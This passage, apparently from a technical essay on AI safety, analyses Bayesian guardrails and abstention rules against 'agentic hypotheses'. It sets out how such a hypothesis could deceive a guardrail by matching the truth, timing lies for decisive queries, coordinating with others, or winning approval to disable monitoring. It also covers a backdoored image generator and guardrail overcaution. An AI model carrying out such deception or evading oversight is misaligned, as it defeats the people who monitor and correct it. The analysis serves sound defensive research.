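They would also let the guardrail reject questions whose conditions fall below a small probability threshold, especially where harm could result, or pass them to a human. One reason is numerical error. If a network's estimates can be off by one in a billion, for instance, its answer to a question with a one-in-a-billion condition is worthless. The other reason is that a capable AI might find loopholes in such questions.

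The same rule limits reweighting. A condition's probability is at most 1 under any hypothesis, so the agentic mass after the question is at most e / P(c). If the guardrail refuses every condition with a probability below one in a thousand, a question can multiply e by at most a thousand. An agentic mass of one in a million can then rise to at most 0.1%. But if e is one in a thousand, the limit is 100%, so the rule gives no protection. Keeping the mass below 1% requires a threshold of at least 100 × e, so the rule works only when e is small before the question.

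The guardrail has to apply the threshold to everything the question supposes, taken together. Two conditions that each have a 1 in 100 chance may pass separately, even though their joint chance may be only 1 in 10,000. The guardrail also has to judge claims rather than exact wording, because any particular page of ordinary prose is extremely improbable.

This rule can conflict with another safety measure from Bengio and colleagues, who suggest asking what would happen if nobody acted on the system's answer, so that the answer cannot make itself true. Hubinger and colleagues object that people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so if they do, something may have gone badly wrong. They suggest that people actually commit to ignoring the answer whenever a random number generator gives a certain result. If that result comes up one time in a hundred, the condition can multiply e by at most a hundred.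 The predictor may still give some weight to the possibility that an AI has tampered with the generator.

Refusing questions with improbable conditions is a serious limitation, because forecasts about new technology often depend on such conditions. Someone planning an electricity grid might ask what would happen if fusion power became cheap within five years, factories could build the reactors quickly and regulators approved them. If each step has a 5% chance given the ones before it, all three have a chance of about one in 8,000 of happening together. A guardrail that blocks any condition less likely than one in a thousand would block this question, even if the condition gave no advantage to any hypothesis with an agent behind it.

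The planner could allow fifty years instead of five, which makes the condition more probable but answers a different question. For requests that test a model's abilities, Hubinger and colleagues suggest working through a list of less and less probable conditions and stopping when the answers no longer improve, since going further only adds risk.

Questions about actions may avoid the reweighting. If the town is deciding whether to send the convoy, the system can treat the crossing as something the town does, as *Shaking the foundations* recommends for a system's own outputs. The simulator's hypothesis then gets no credit for predicting the crossing, and its weight stays at 0.0006. A guardrail could treat a proposed action the same way, but it would then lose any evidence the proposal gives about the AI that made it. The method is less useful for discoveries, because nobody can decide that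 fusion will be cheap, and the planner may need to know how it became cheap.

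## Can an agentic hypothesis save its influence for a few decisive queries?

In the bridge town, the simulator's operator let everything run normally until the town asked about the second bridge. Any agent behind a hypothesis can likewise match the true hypothesis on ordinary questions, so that the data never count against it, and depart from the truth only on a decisive query, meaning one where a single wrong answer does large or irreversible harm.

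The agent has a reason to wait, because its hypothesis can lose nearly all its weight if it lies. Suppose the bribery hypothesis is true, so the second bridge has a 0.4 chance of staying sound, but the simulator puts the chance at 0.99. A crack then has probability 0.01 under the simulator's hypothesis and 0.6 under the bribery hypothesis. If the bridge cracks, the odds of the simulator's hypothesis against the bribery hypothesis fall by a factor of 60. If the bridge stays sound by luck, those odds rise by a factor of about 2.5.

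### A limit on total error

A classical theorem limits the total error of a posterior average, measured by log loss. The log loss of a prediction is ln(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. The loss is 0 when p is 1, about 0.69 when p is one half, and about 6.9 when p is one in a thousand.

Log losses add up when probabilities multiply. The average's probabilities for successive outcomes multiply to M(data), the weighted sum over all hypotheses of the probability each gives to the data. One term of that sum belongs to the true hypothesis T, which has prior weight w. The other terms can't be negative, so

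M(data) ≥ w × P(data | T).

Taking logarithms gives

total log loss of the average − total log loss of T ≤ ln(1/w).

This bound holds for any data sequence of any length, so it also holds in expectation. If w is 1/1,024, the average's excess loss over the true hypothesis never exceeds 6.93, even after a billion predictions.

The limit is easiest to see when T gives probability 1 to everything that happens. Whenever the average gives the actual outcome a probability below one half, Bayes' rule more than doubles T's weight. A starting weight of 1/1,024 can double only ten times before it reaches 1, so the average can make at most ten such errors. For a starting weight of w, it can make at most log₂(1/w).

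No other method can guarantee a much lower limit on errors. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and each set could be a hypothesis with weight 1/1,024. Whatever a predictor answers, there is one hypothesis that, if true, means all ten answers are wrong. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* uses an argument of this kind to show that the error limits cannot be improved in general.

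Small errors use up much less of the limit than large ones. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) states the theorem for squared error, with the same limit of ln(1/w). If the average is off by one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, the squared errors for "yes" and "no" add up to 0.0002. A limit of 6.93 therefore leaves room for about 35,000 such errors.

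For a realistic w, the limit is nearly useless at the start. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that under a length-based prior, the limit grows in proportion to the length of the true hypothesis, so more complicated worlds take longer to learn. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano guesses that the correct hypothesis about a human being has a prior weight below 2^(−10¹⁴), which would allow a hundred trillion errors.

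But we can start counting errors at any point. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* considers the errors still to come after some data have arrived, and the derivation above then works with T's current posterior mass in place of w. We can also treat all the honest hypotheses as one, with weight 1 − e, where e is the combined mass of the agentic hypotheses. The agentic hypotheses can then add at most ln(1/(1 − e)) to the system's total log loss on everything it later observes, which is about 0.01 when e is 0.01.

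### What the limit leaves out

An agent could use that entire allowance on one question. If it denies a harm that then happens, the average has given the harm 99% of its honest probability, a loss of exactly ln(1/0.99). The theorem limits the total loss but doesn't weight answers by their consequences, so a system could answer a million questions about the weather perfectly and make its only error about the convoy.

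The theorem also doesn't determine when the errors occur. Poland and Hutter note that it gives no rate at which the errors must shrink, because they need not shrink steadily. A long record of good predictions is therefore weak evidence against a hypothesis whose agent is waiting for a decisive query.

The theorem also assumes that the system sees each outcome before it makes the next prediction, but often nobody sees the outcome. If the system predicts that the bridge will collapse under the convoy, the town keeps the convoy at home and never learns whether the bridge would have held. The agent has then changed the decision without its hypothesis losing any weight. The hypothesis could also keep its weight after a disaster that left nobody to record the outcome.

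This matters especially for the Scientist AI, whose Predictor trains on a fixed dataset. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the consequences of an answer can enter only a later, larger dataset, used for a later training run. Until that run, false predictions don't reduce the mass of the agentic hypotheses, which shifts only through facts that people include in their questions. An agent therefore doesn't have to ration its lies between training runs, and the protection during that time comes from the limit on its influence over each answer.

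### Hypotheses that take turns

The most probable hypothesis used alone can make about 1/w errors, as mentioned earlier, and Poland and Hutter give an example that shows how. (They call this method MDL, for minimum description length, because the most probable hypothesis is also the one that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data.)

Their example can be restated with a bridge that will never collapse. One hypothesis predicts this, and 1,023 others each predict a collapse on a different one of the next 1,023 days. All 1,024 start with equal weight. Suppose the system breaks ties in favour of the hypothesis with the nearest date. Every morning for 1,023 days, it then predicts a collapse that day, and every evening it rules out one more hypothesis.

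The average initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,024 to a collapse. This probability rises as hypotheses drop out, but it stays at or below 10% until the last eight days and reaches one half only on the last day. Over the whole period, these probabilities add up to about 6.5, just within the limit of 6.93.

Cohen considers such a long run of single errors far-fetched in the early stages of learning. He expects any given paragraph of text to rule out at least half of the hypotheses with more prior weight than the truth. Christiano answers that this phase has to end if there are any treacherous hypotheses to worry about. Those that survive it can all predict well, and each may err only once, when its agent chooses.

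Christiano's own example is harsher, because the false hypotheses also agree with one another on the decisive query. There are N hypotheses about what a human would do, one of them true, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On every decision, N − 1 hypotheses agree and one differs. Usually the one that differs is false and implies that the right action would be catastrophic. On one decision, which nobody can identify beforehand, the true hypothesis differs, and all the others predict the same catastrophic action.

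If N is 1,024, the starting weights are equal, and the catastrophic decision is the 500th, then 499 false hypotheses will have dissented and dropped out by that point. Of the 525 that remain, 524 recommend the catastrophe, so the average gives it a weight of 99.8%. The system makes only one error in 1,024 decisions, far fewer than the ten the theorem allows, but that error is catastrophic. Christiano concludes that a system in this position would have to ask the human about all N decisions.

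The example depends on false hypotheses holding nearly all the mass. If the same 1,023 hypotheses held 1% of it in total, their agreement on the 500th decision would move the average by at most one percentage point.

### Would they spread out or crowd together?

Cohen and Christiano disagree about whether many treacherous hypotheses would take turns lying. The system discussed in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* consults a human when its leading hypotheses disagree, so spreading out the lies would exhaust the human's patience. Cohen calls this a public good among the treacherous hypotheses. All of them would benefit if the human gave up, but one that lies early is caught and gains nothing from it. He also expects many of them to lie at the same moments, because some moments are far more important than others, and a single question to the human would then expose them all.

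Christiano thinks this would be a mistake that competent agents avoid. The human is almost sure to be watching at a moment that many agents choose, so an agent would do better to choose a quieter one. He compares the agents to firms choosing a country to sell in, which would be unlikely to all enter the one market where competition has wiped out the profits. If the human will answer only a billion questions and there are a billion competent treacherous hypotheses, he argues, people should expect to lose at least as much as they would from the billionth-best opportunity for treachery.

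Cohen replies that the order of events defeats this plan. The agents first choose when to deviate, and the system then asks for help whenever one of them does. An agent therefore can't exploit a moment when the system wouldn't otherwise ask for help, because its own deviation triggers a request. Some agent would have to sacrifice itself by deviating first, for the benefit of others with different goals.

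Cohen's argument seems stronger as long as the system notices every deviation. Christiano's argument becomes strong again if people limit their questions in advance, because that leaves some opportunities to deviate unguarded.

An averaging system does not react when one hypothesis disagrees with the rest, so a lone liar runs no special risk, but it also achieves very little. Suppose 1,000 agentic hypotheses hold 0.07% of the mass each, the honest estimate of some harm is 5%, and a guardrail blocks anything above 2%. If one agent gives the harm zero probability, the average falls to 4.997%. If all 1,000 do so together, it falls to 1.5% and the guardrail approves the action. The danger is therefore that many agents lie on the same query. Taking turns to lie, which is the worst case for a system that asks for help, is nearly harmless here.

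The agents could all target the same decision without communicating, because each could work out which decision matters most and expect the others to do the same. But they would have to want the same answer. Cohen points out that agents with different goals must make different false predictions to have different effects. If half of the 1,000 agents deny the harm and the other half invent it, the average predicted probability of harm rises to 36.5% and the guardrail blocks the action.

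### Could they cooperate?

In the same discussion, Evan Hubinger asks why capable agents could not solve such a coordination problem. He imagines a group of hypotheses that copy the truth perfectly until the system no longer consults the true hypothesis, and then all deviate at once.

Cohen objects that the agents never meet and each has only one chance to act, so a hypothesis that stops cooperating would benefit from the others' restraint as much as they do. He compares the situation to public fruit trees, where people who wait for the fruit to ripen lose it to people who pick it early. Hubinger answers that some hypotheses cooperate unconditionally, whether or not that is reasonable. Cohen accepts that someone could write such hypotheses down, but says that if they don't arise naturally from simple starting conditions, the instruction to cooperate takes extra bits to specify, which lowers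 their prior weight.

Another commenter, Ofer, suggests that the agents might not need to cooperate if their goals overlap. An agent with a 0.1% chance of taking control itself might rather see another agent succeed than have people shut everything down. Cohen thinks few agents would reason this way, because a world run by a random other agent would probably contain almost nothing they value.

That last point is a guess about the values of agents nobody has observed. Cohen has a firmer argument against waiting. When the data come from the true hypothesis, the inverse of its posterior mass does not rise in expectation. If the truth holds half the mass now, the inverse is 2, and it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 200, which corresponds to a mass of 0.5%. If an agent copies the truth's predictions exactly, the ratio of its mass to the truth's stays the same.

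Patience therefore protects the mass an agent already has, and lets the agent choose where to use it, but doesn't add to it.

### What good timing can achieve

With a 2% threshold, an agent with 1% of the mass can change the decision by denying a harm only if the honest estimate is between 2% and 2.02%, as calculated earlier. An agent that lied at random would rarely do so on a question in that range, but one that can wait will find such a question. If 10,000 questions have honest estimates spread evenly between 0 and 10%, about 20 fall in the range.

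The agent gains little from this, because each of those 20 actions carries a risk of at most 2.02%, and the developers had already accepted 2%. It still gains something from the choice, because a 2.02% risk of losing a lorry and the same risk of losing a city both fall in the gap. Developers can address this by setting lower thresholds for larger harms.

With more mass, the agent can do much more harm by choosing when to act. At e = 0.9, it can get approval for any action with an honest risk below 20%. It could let thousands of such chances pass, keeping its record clean, and wait for one on which a whole city depends. A question whose condition favours the agentic hypotheses has the same effect as more mass, because it raises e for that answer.

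Timing also helps an agent when a decision is close. If a town must choose between two bridges and the honest hypotheses put their chances of surviving at 90.1% and 90.0%, an agent with little weight can reverse the choice. By the honest estimates, this lowers the chance that the chosen bridge survives by only a tenth of a percentage point. The loss could be much larger if the agent knows something that the honest hypotheses don't account for, but the town might equally have chosen the worse bridge without the agent's influence.

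### Does serious harm need many wrong answers?

Bengio and colleagues assume in their safety argument that serious harm requires many coordinated wrong safety judgements or very large errors. The argument covers only harms that meet this condition, and they leave isolated honest mistakes out of scope.

The examples suit the premise well. An AI system that escapes human oversight, or gathers money and power for one actor, would normally have to get many separate steps past a guardrail. In another example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail must wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each user. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000 errors.

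Bengio and colleagues offer that number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. The calculation concerns networks that depart from the posterior by accident, but with an agentic hypothesis inside the posterior, one agent chooses all 10,000 answers, so they are coordinated from the start. If e is large enough to get one reply approved, it may be large enough to get all replies of similar risk approved.

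Checking answers as they arrive helps against a plan that needs many errors. Suppose a plan needs twenty wrong answers, each confidently contradicting what people soon observe, and the system updates after each one. If the true hypothesis is deterministic and has a weight of 1/1,024, the average can make at most ten such errors, so the plan fails. The chatbot would be much harder to stop this way, because the harm from a single reply may appear months later or never.

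Some harms could follow from a single answer. A laboratory might ask whether a virus is safe to release into the wild, for example to control pests. If the honest estimate of the probability of disaster is 60%, an agent would need about 97% of the mass to bring it below a 2% threshold. Bengio and colleagues' premise covers this case because the single error has to be very large. Averaging also protects against it if e is small, no matter how carefully the agent chose when to act.

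False alarms are harder to handle. Suppose a military early-warning system uses the model to estimate the probability that missiles are on their way, and without the agent's influence the estimate would be one in a million. An agent with 1% of the probability mass can raise it to about 1%. That should not trigger a counterattack, but it might put bombers in the air, which another country could take for the start of a war. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that situations where withholding carries its own risk need separate analysis.

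The premise is weakest for approvals that remove later checks. Bengio and colleagues' example of escaping oversight includes persuading operators to disable monitoring. If a guardrail wrongly approves switching off the monitoring for a night, it may never review the rest of the plan, so a plan with many steps may need only one wrong safety judgement. A good guardrail would count the later steps when it estimates the harm of the first, and an accurate estimate should then be well above the threshold for blocking the action. Developers could also set a much lower threshold for any action that weakens the guardrail.

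The harm one answer can do also depends on what counts as an answer. A 10,000-line program may answer one question, but it contains thousands of choices that have to fit together. If the system samples that program, a schemer may write all of it, just as it may control a whole conversation, and can then include every line that a coordinated plan requires.

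## Does abstaining when plausible hypotheses disagree give a stronger bound?

Averaging protects people only while agentic hypotheses hold little of the probability mass. If they hold 90% of it and assign zero probability to a harm that the honest hypotheses put at 5%, the average is 0.5%, and a guardrail with a 2% threshold approves the action.

A cautious system could instead act only when every plausible hypothesis, meaning every one with enough posterior mass to be worth consulting, permits the action. When these hypotheses disagree, the system abstains by withholding its answer or asking a human. An agent that wants a dangerous action to go ahead then gains little from holding most of the mass, because the true hypothesis can block the action with a small fraction of it.

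### Giving each action its lowest probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) applies this idea to a program that learns to imitate a person, called the demonstrator. The program learns while it acts, in a world that never resets, so it may not be able to recover from a mistake. Each hypothesis gives a probability to every action the demonstrator could take after every possible history.

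At each step, the program ranks the hypotheses by posterior mass. It keeps a hypothesis if its mass is at least α times the combined mass of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it, where α is a cutoff between 0 and 1 that the developers choose. After the first crack in the bridge town, the masses were 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and, for the simulator, 0.0006. With α = 0.01, the first three hypotheses stay and the simulator drops out. With α = 0.0001, all four stay. The kept set has at most 1/α members, because the hypothesis in nth place holds at most 1/n of the mass of the top n.

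The program then gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives it. Suppose two hypotheses remain about what a careful inspector would do with the second bridge. The honest one gives "approve" 0.4 and "close" 0.6, and the agentic one gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The program therefore approves the bridge with probability 0.4, closes it with probability 0.01, and asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability of 0.59. If the two hypotheses agreed exactly, the lowest probabilities would add up to 1 and the program would never ask.

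If the honest hypothesis is true, the agentic hypothesis still raises the chance of approval from 0.4 to about 0.64 by making the program less likely to close the bridge. The demonstrator approves the bridge four times in ten when asked, so the total chance is 0.4 + 0.59 × 0.4. But if the true hypothesis is in the set and the program asks with probability q, no action can become more than 1 + q times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge. An action that the demonstrator would take one time in a million therefore has a chance of at most two in a million at that step, however much mass the agent holds. If the program sampled from the average instead, an agent with 90% of the mass could raise that chance to 90%.

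A similar weakness of averages affects a common way of training language models. Developers penalise a model for straying from a trusted policy, but that policy is only a prediction of what people would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that the penalty can be too small when the prediction is Bayesian. The penalty for always taking some action is ln(1/p), where p is the action's predicted probability. If a trusted person would take the action one time in a trillion, the penalty should be about 28. But a false hypothesis with 1% of the mass may give the action probability 1. The average is then about 0.01, and the penalty is only 4.6. Using the lowest probability in the plausible set would keep the penalty at about 28 or more, as long as the set includes the true hypothesis.

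### Why the true hypothesis usually stays in the set

Cohen's argument against patient agents relied on the fact that the inverse of the true hypothesis's mass does not rise in expectation. This follows from Bayes' rule. If the true hypothesis T has mass m, and the posterior average gives the next observation x probability M(x), then observing x changes the mass of T to m × P(x | T) / M(x), so its inverse becomes M(x) / (m × P(x | T)).

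Because T is true, x occurs with probability P(x | T). To get the expected inverse, we multiply each possible inverse by this probability, which gives M(x) / m, and sum over every x that T allows. The values of M(x) sum to at most 1, so the expected inverse is at most its starting value, 1/m.

The true hypothesis's weight therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value w, by the same reasoning that limited how often a schemer could take over a conversation. If developers set α to w/100, the true hypothesis stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 99%. For any α, the probability is at least 1 − α/w. The argument makes no assumption about what the other hypotheses predict, so an agent can't defeat the bound with good timing.

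Developers need to know roughly how large w is. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but say they have no general guidance on estimating w. If α is too high, the set may exclude the truth. If it is too low, the set fills with implausible hypotheses and the program asks more questions.

### The limit on bad events

The main theorem assumes that the demonstrator's real policy is one of a finite or countable list of hypotheses, with starting weight w above zero. It also assumes that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whether the program or the demonstrator chose it.

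Take any bad event that could happen within t steps, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator acted the whole time. When the program runs instead, the probability that the event happens while the true hypothesis stays in the set throughout is at most

t²s / [ln(t²s / 27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s)^(1/3) / (3p^(1/3)))]³,

where s = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³.

This limit approaches zero as p does, but very slowly. The theorem does not limit how bad the event can be. Another theorem limits how often the program asks questions. If q is the probability that it asks at a given step, the expected sum of q³ over all steps is at most s, so questions must become rare, though they may never stop.

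Cohen and colleagues tested the program on an invented travel agency, where it chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It made each choice by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant had a Michelin star. The program had about half a million hypotheses about the demonstrator's habits, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. At step 1,000 of one run, the leading hypothesis assigned a probability of 0.22 to a certain combination of features for one client. Another plausible hypothesis assigned it 0.11, so the program used 0.11.

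A client would quit once the recommendations had clearly stopped matching their tastes. No client quit in 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and the program asked an average of 487 questions per run, about 4% of the times a client needed a restaurant.

The theorems give far weaker limits for the same set-up. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, and the limit on bad events falls below 1 only if p is less than about 10 to the power of −2.7 × 10¹⁹. The theorem proves that a limit exists, but the travel agency example is a better guide to how the program might perform. None of the example's hypotheses was agentic, however, so it doesn't show how many questions a determined agent could force.

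### Counting the questions

Vanessa Kosoy gives a much better count for a simpler system in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The system makes yes-or-no predictions about a human, and every hypothesis predicts with certainty. Agentic hypotheses start with a total mass of at most e, and the true hypothesis starts with at least w. The system first discards every hypothesis with mass below w, then discards any hypothesis that makes a wrong prediction.

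For each decision, the system adds up the starting mass of the surviving hypotheses that predict yes and of those that predict no. It answers yes if the yes total is larger by more than e, or if none of the survivors predicts no. It answers no under the same conditions in reverse. Otherwise it asks the human.

The agentic hypotheses contribute at most e, so if "yes" leads by more than e, it would still lead without them. The true hypothesis is among the survivors, so if they are unanimous, it agrees with them.

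The system asks only when the two sides are within e of each other. While the surviving mass is much larger than e, each answer therefore eliminates about half of it, and after roughly log₂(1/e) questions only about e is left. From then on, neither side can lead by more than e, so the system answers only when the survivors are unanimous. Every question now eliminates at least one hypothesis. Each survivor weighs at least w, so there are at most about e/w of them. The total number of questions is on the order of

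log(1/e) + e/w.

With e = 0.01 and w = one in a million, the first term is about 7 and the second is 10,000. A person answering one question a minute would need about four working weeks, whether the system made a million decisions or a trillion.

Paul Christiano agrees that this settles the count for a human who always answers the same way. If the human's choices are partly random, an agent could shift the probabilities slightly instead of lying outright, and Christiano expects the count to grow to about (e/w)², or 100 million in this example. Michael Cohen cautions that, in the random case, a series of probabilities can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum.

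Kosoy also assumes that a predictor without agentic hypotheses is safe, and would like a formal justification for this. Elsewhere in the discussion, Kosoy notes that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each one came from a different harmless hypothesis. For example, a system might close the north bridge for repairs based on one hypothesis and the south bridge based on another, which together would cut off the town.

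A short list of hypotheses makes such a count possible. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, in general, an algorithm that doesn't constantly ask a human for help is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the human's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the program asks for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen, rather than when hypotheses disagree. The share of steps on which it asks and its average shortfall against the human both fall towards zero. But the total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions and a million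 steps, that is more than half a million, ignoring constants.

### The most alarmed plausible hypothesis

A guardrail can apply the same caution to estimates of harm. The guardrail in the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues builds the plausible set by the same rule and uses the highest probability of harm that any hypothesis in the set gives. Let δ be the failure rate that developers will accept. If α is below δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate, for any action at any time. This holds because the true hypothesis is probably in the set, and when it is, the highest estimate is at least as high as the true one.

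The table compares this rule with averaging. It assumes that α is low enough for every hypothesis mentioned to be in the set.

| Situation | Average | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The true hypothesis has 1% of the mass and foresees certain disaster, and the others foresee none | 1% | 100% |
| Agentic hypotheses with 90% of the mass deny a harm that the honest ones put at 5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| An agentic hypothesis with a millionth of the mass invents a certain harm, and the honest ones put it at 0.1% | 0.1001% | 100% |

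The abstention rule also helps when the data can't distinguish harm from a record of harm. One hypothesis may predict when harm happens, and another when the instruments record it. As long as the instruments work, both fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. If the hypothesis about actual harm counts tampering with the instruments as a harm, a guardrail that uses both hypotheses can block the first attempt at tampering.

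Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in the simulation described earlier, where a program chose among ten levers and a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion. The program favoured levers with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicted with safety. At α = 1, the plausible set contains only the most probable hypothesis. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected a lever and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, with sometimes more and sometimes fewer explosions.

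In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues had the program choose levers at random without a guardrail and compared the rule's estimates with the true risks. When α was large, the rule usually underestimated the danger of levers with a true 50% chance of exploding. The 1,024 hypotheses started with equal weights, so a 99% guarantee requires α below about one in 100,000. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect both a strong guarantee and a useful system, at least when hypotheses are this hard to tell apart.

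Later designs use the idea less strictly. In the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail estimates the probability that an answer violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues returns to the posterior average. One reason to prefer the average is that it takes less computation. According to the 2024 paper, approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

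### How a small minority can force abstention

Under averaging, a hypothesis with a millionth of the mass can move an estimate by at most a millionth. Under abstention, any hypothesis in the plausible set can block an action by disagreeing, however little its mass exceeds the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff makes the true hypothesis less likely to be excluded, but it also admits more hypotheses that can block actions.

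How long the obstruction lasts depends on whether anyone checks it. In Kosoy's system, each disagreement prompts a question to a human, whose answer eliminates every hypothesis that was wrong. If a guardrail only blocks the action, there may never be evidence of whether the harm would have happened, so a hypothesis that falsely predicts harm can keep its probability. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem in the 2024 paper, since some simple hypotheses could fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate safe actions to provide evidence against such hypotheses.

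An agent can also steer by blocking selectively. Suppose the town can send its convoy over any of three bridges, all safe under the honest hypotheses. If the agent falsely predicts harm on two of them, only the third is left. The true hypothesis still guarantees that this bridge is safe enough, so the agent can't choose a disaster this way, but it can choose among the options that would otherwise pass the test.

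One way to remove the veto is to require agreement from a majority instead of from everyone. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, do this with several separately built models, of which at least s are safe, though nobody knows which. The program picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then looks up the probability that every model gives to that output, and accepts the output with probability

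(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities).

The program abstains if it rejects R outputs in a row. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If one model is certain to produce a particular output and the other two each give it a probability of one in a million, the program accepts it about three times in a million.

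When s = 1, the program uses only the lowest probability, so a single hostile model can force it to abstain. When two of three models are safe, a hostile model can't do this as long as the safe models overlap, meaning that they often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. With an overlap of 20%, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9 to the power R, or about 12% after 20 rounds.

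Kalai and colleagues tried this with two ordinary copies of an image generator and a third altered to hide a made-up credit card number in every picture. A random choice among the three would return a doctored picture one time in three. Over 30 prompts, their program never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one round and on none when allowed four. The test was easy because the altered copy was certain to produce its own picture, which made it simple to detect. Long texts are harder, since even two harmless language models may assign very different probabilities to the same page.

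*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by using the record of failed samples to identify unsafe models and exclude them from the group's decision. But a majority rule protects people only if most of the models are safe. If it were applied to a posterior, it would fail once agentic hypotheses held most of the probability mass, which is when the unanimous rule is most useful.

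### Christiano's three worries

Christiano accepts Kosoy's count but doubts that e/w is small. For the reasons discussed earlier, he gives significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Asking 2¹⁰⁰ questions at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

Kosoy first replied that such a large ratio would mean we almost certainly live in a simulation, in which case AI risk would be the least of our problems, but later withdrew this and proposed repairing the prior instead. Cohen replies that mass is the wrong thing to count, because an agentic hypothesis with a thousand times the mass of the truth still takes only one question to expose.

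The same applies to the 2¹⁰⁰ variants that Christiano gets by adding useless bits to one treacherous program. They all lie at the same moment, so one question eliminates them all. The number of questions becomes astronomical only if the variants lie at many different moments, for example by taking turns.

Christiano also worries about the cost of running so many hypotheses. An efficient learning method probably runs one hypothesis most of the time, so consulting every plausible one could multiply the cost of each answer by e/w. If e/w were 10,000, a system that cost $1 an hour to run would cost $10,000 an hour.

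Kosoy answers that a good algorithm could consider a few plausible hypotheses without running them all, because an agentic hypothesis is an efficient algorithm that has to keep track of both the truth and its own false story. Kosoy suggests training a network on artificial worlds to recognise when it should ask. The network would score zero for asking, slightly above zero for an accurate prediction, and far below zero for greatly overestimating the probability of any outcome.

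Evan Hubinger objects that nothing guarantees a trained network will pursue that score, and that a deceptive one could behave well until it recognised that training was over. Kosoy replies that if the real world resembles a random draw from the artificial ones, the network can't tell it apart from them. Hubinger thinks that any competitive system will have to see real data, such as text from the internet, which would let it tell the difference.

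Kosoy also suggests training several networks from different random starting points and asking the human when they disagree. Hubinger points to evidence that networks trained by the same process behave very similarly, more so as they get larger. If they all make the same mistake, they will agree, and the system will not ask the human.

Christiano's last worry is that waiting for a human may be unsafe, especially if many systems stop at once. Suppose a million delivery vehicles use the same plausible set. An agentic hypothesis that disagrees about one kind of junction could stop every vehicle that reaches one, and the company would need thousands of people to answer at the same time. Kosoy says the safety of asking "can and should be questioned", but replies that people could begin with a single AI project that researches how to organise the world instead of controlling trillions of robots.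 Unlike a vehicle in traffic or a surgical robot during an operation, a research project can wait a week for an answer.

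## Do trained networks average over hypotheses at all?

The limit of e on an agent's influence holds for an exact average over every hypothesis. Nobody can list every hypothesis, so a real system has to approximate this average. The simplest way is to draw some hypotheses at random in proportion to their posterior mass and average their answers with equal weight.

Suppose agentic hypotheses hold 1% of the probability mass and the system draws 20 hypotheses. The chance that at least one is agentic is again 18%. Each draw has 5% of the vote, so a single agentic draw has five times the influence that agentic hypotheses would have in an exact average. The chance that two or more draws are agentic is 1.7%.

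That is rarely enough to hide a serious harm. If every honest hypothesis gives the harm a 5% probability, and a guardrail approves anything below 2%, the agents need 13 of the 20 draws, and the chance of getting them is less than one in 10²¹. With three draws they need two, and the chance is about one in 3,400. With one draw, which is single-hypothesis sampling, the chance is one in 100.

Inventing a harm is easier. If the estimated probability of harm would be 0.1% without the agent, an agent with 1% of the probability mass can raise an exact average only to 1.1%, and the guardrail still approves the action. With a sample of 20 hypotheses, drawing the agent just once raises the estimate to about 5%, which is enough for the guardrail to block the action. The agent is drawn at least once in 18% of such samples.

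A small sample can also miss an honest warning. Suppose the honest estimate of the risk of disaster is 5% because hypotheses with 5% of the mass assign disaster a probability of 1 and the rest assign it 0. There is a 36% chance that 20 draws include none of the hypotheses that predict disaster, in which case the system reports no risk. With 200 draws, the chance that the estimate falls below 2% is less than 1%.

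### Who picks the explanations?

In the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper, the Explainer chooses what to average over by proposing sets of unobserved statements. For each set, the Predictor draws a truth value for every statement and answers the question using those values. The system then averages the answers from several sets.

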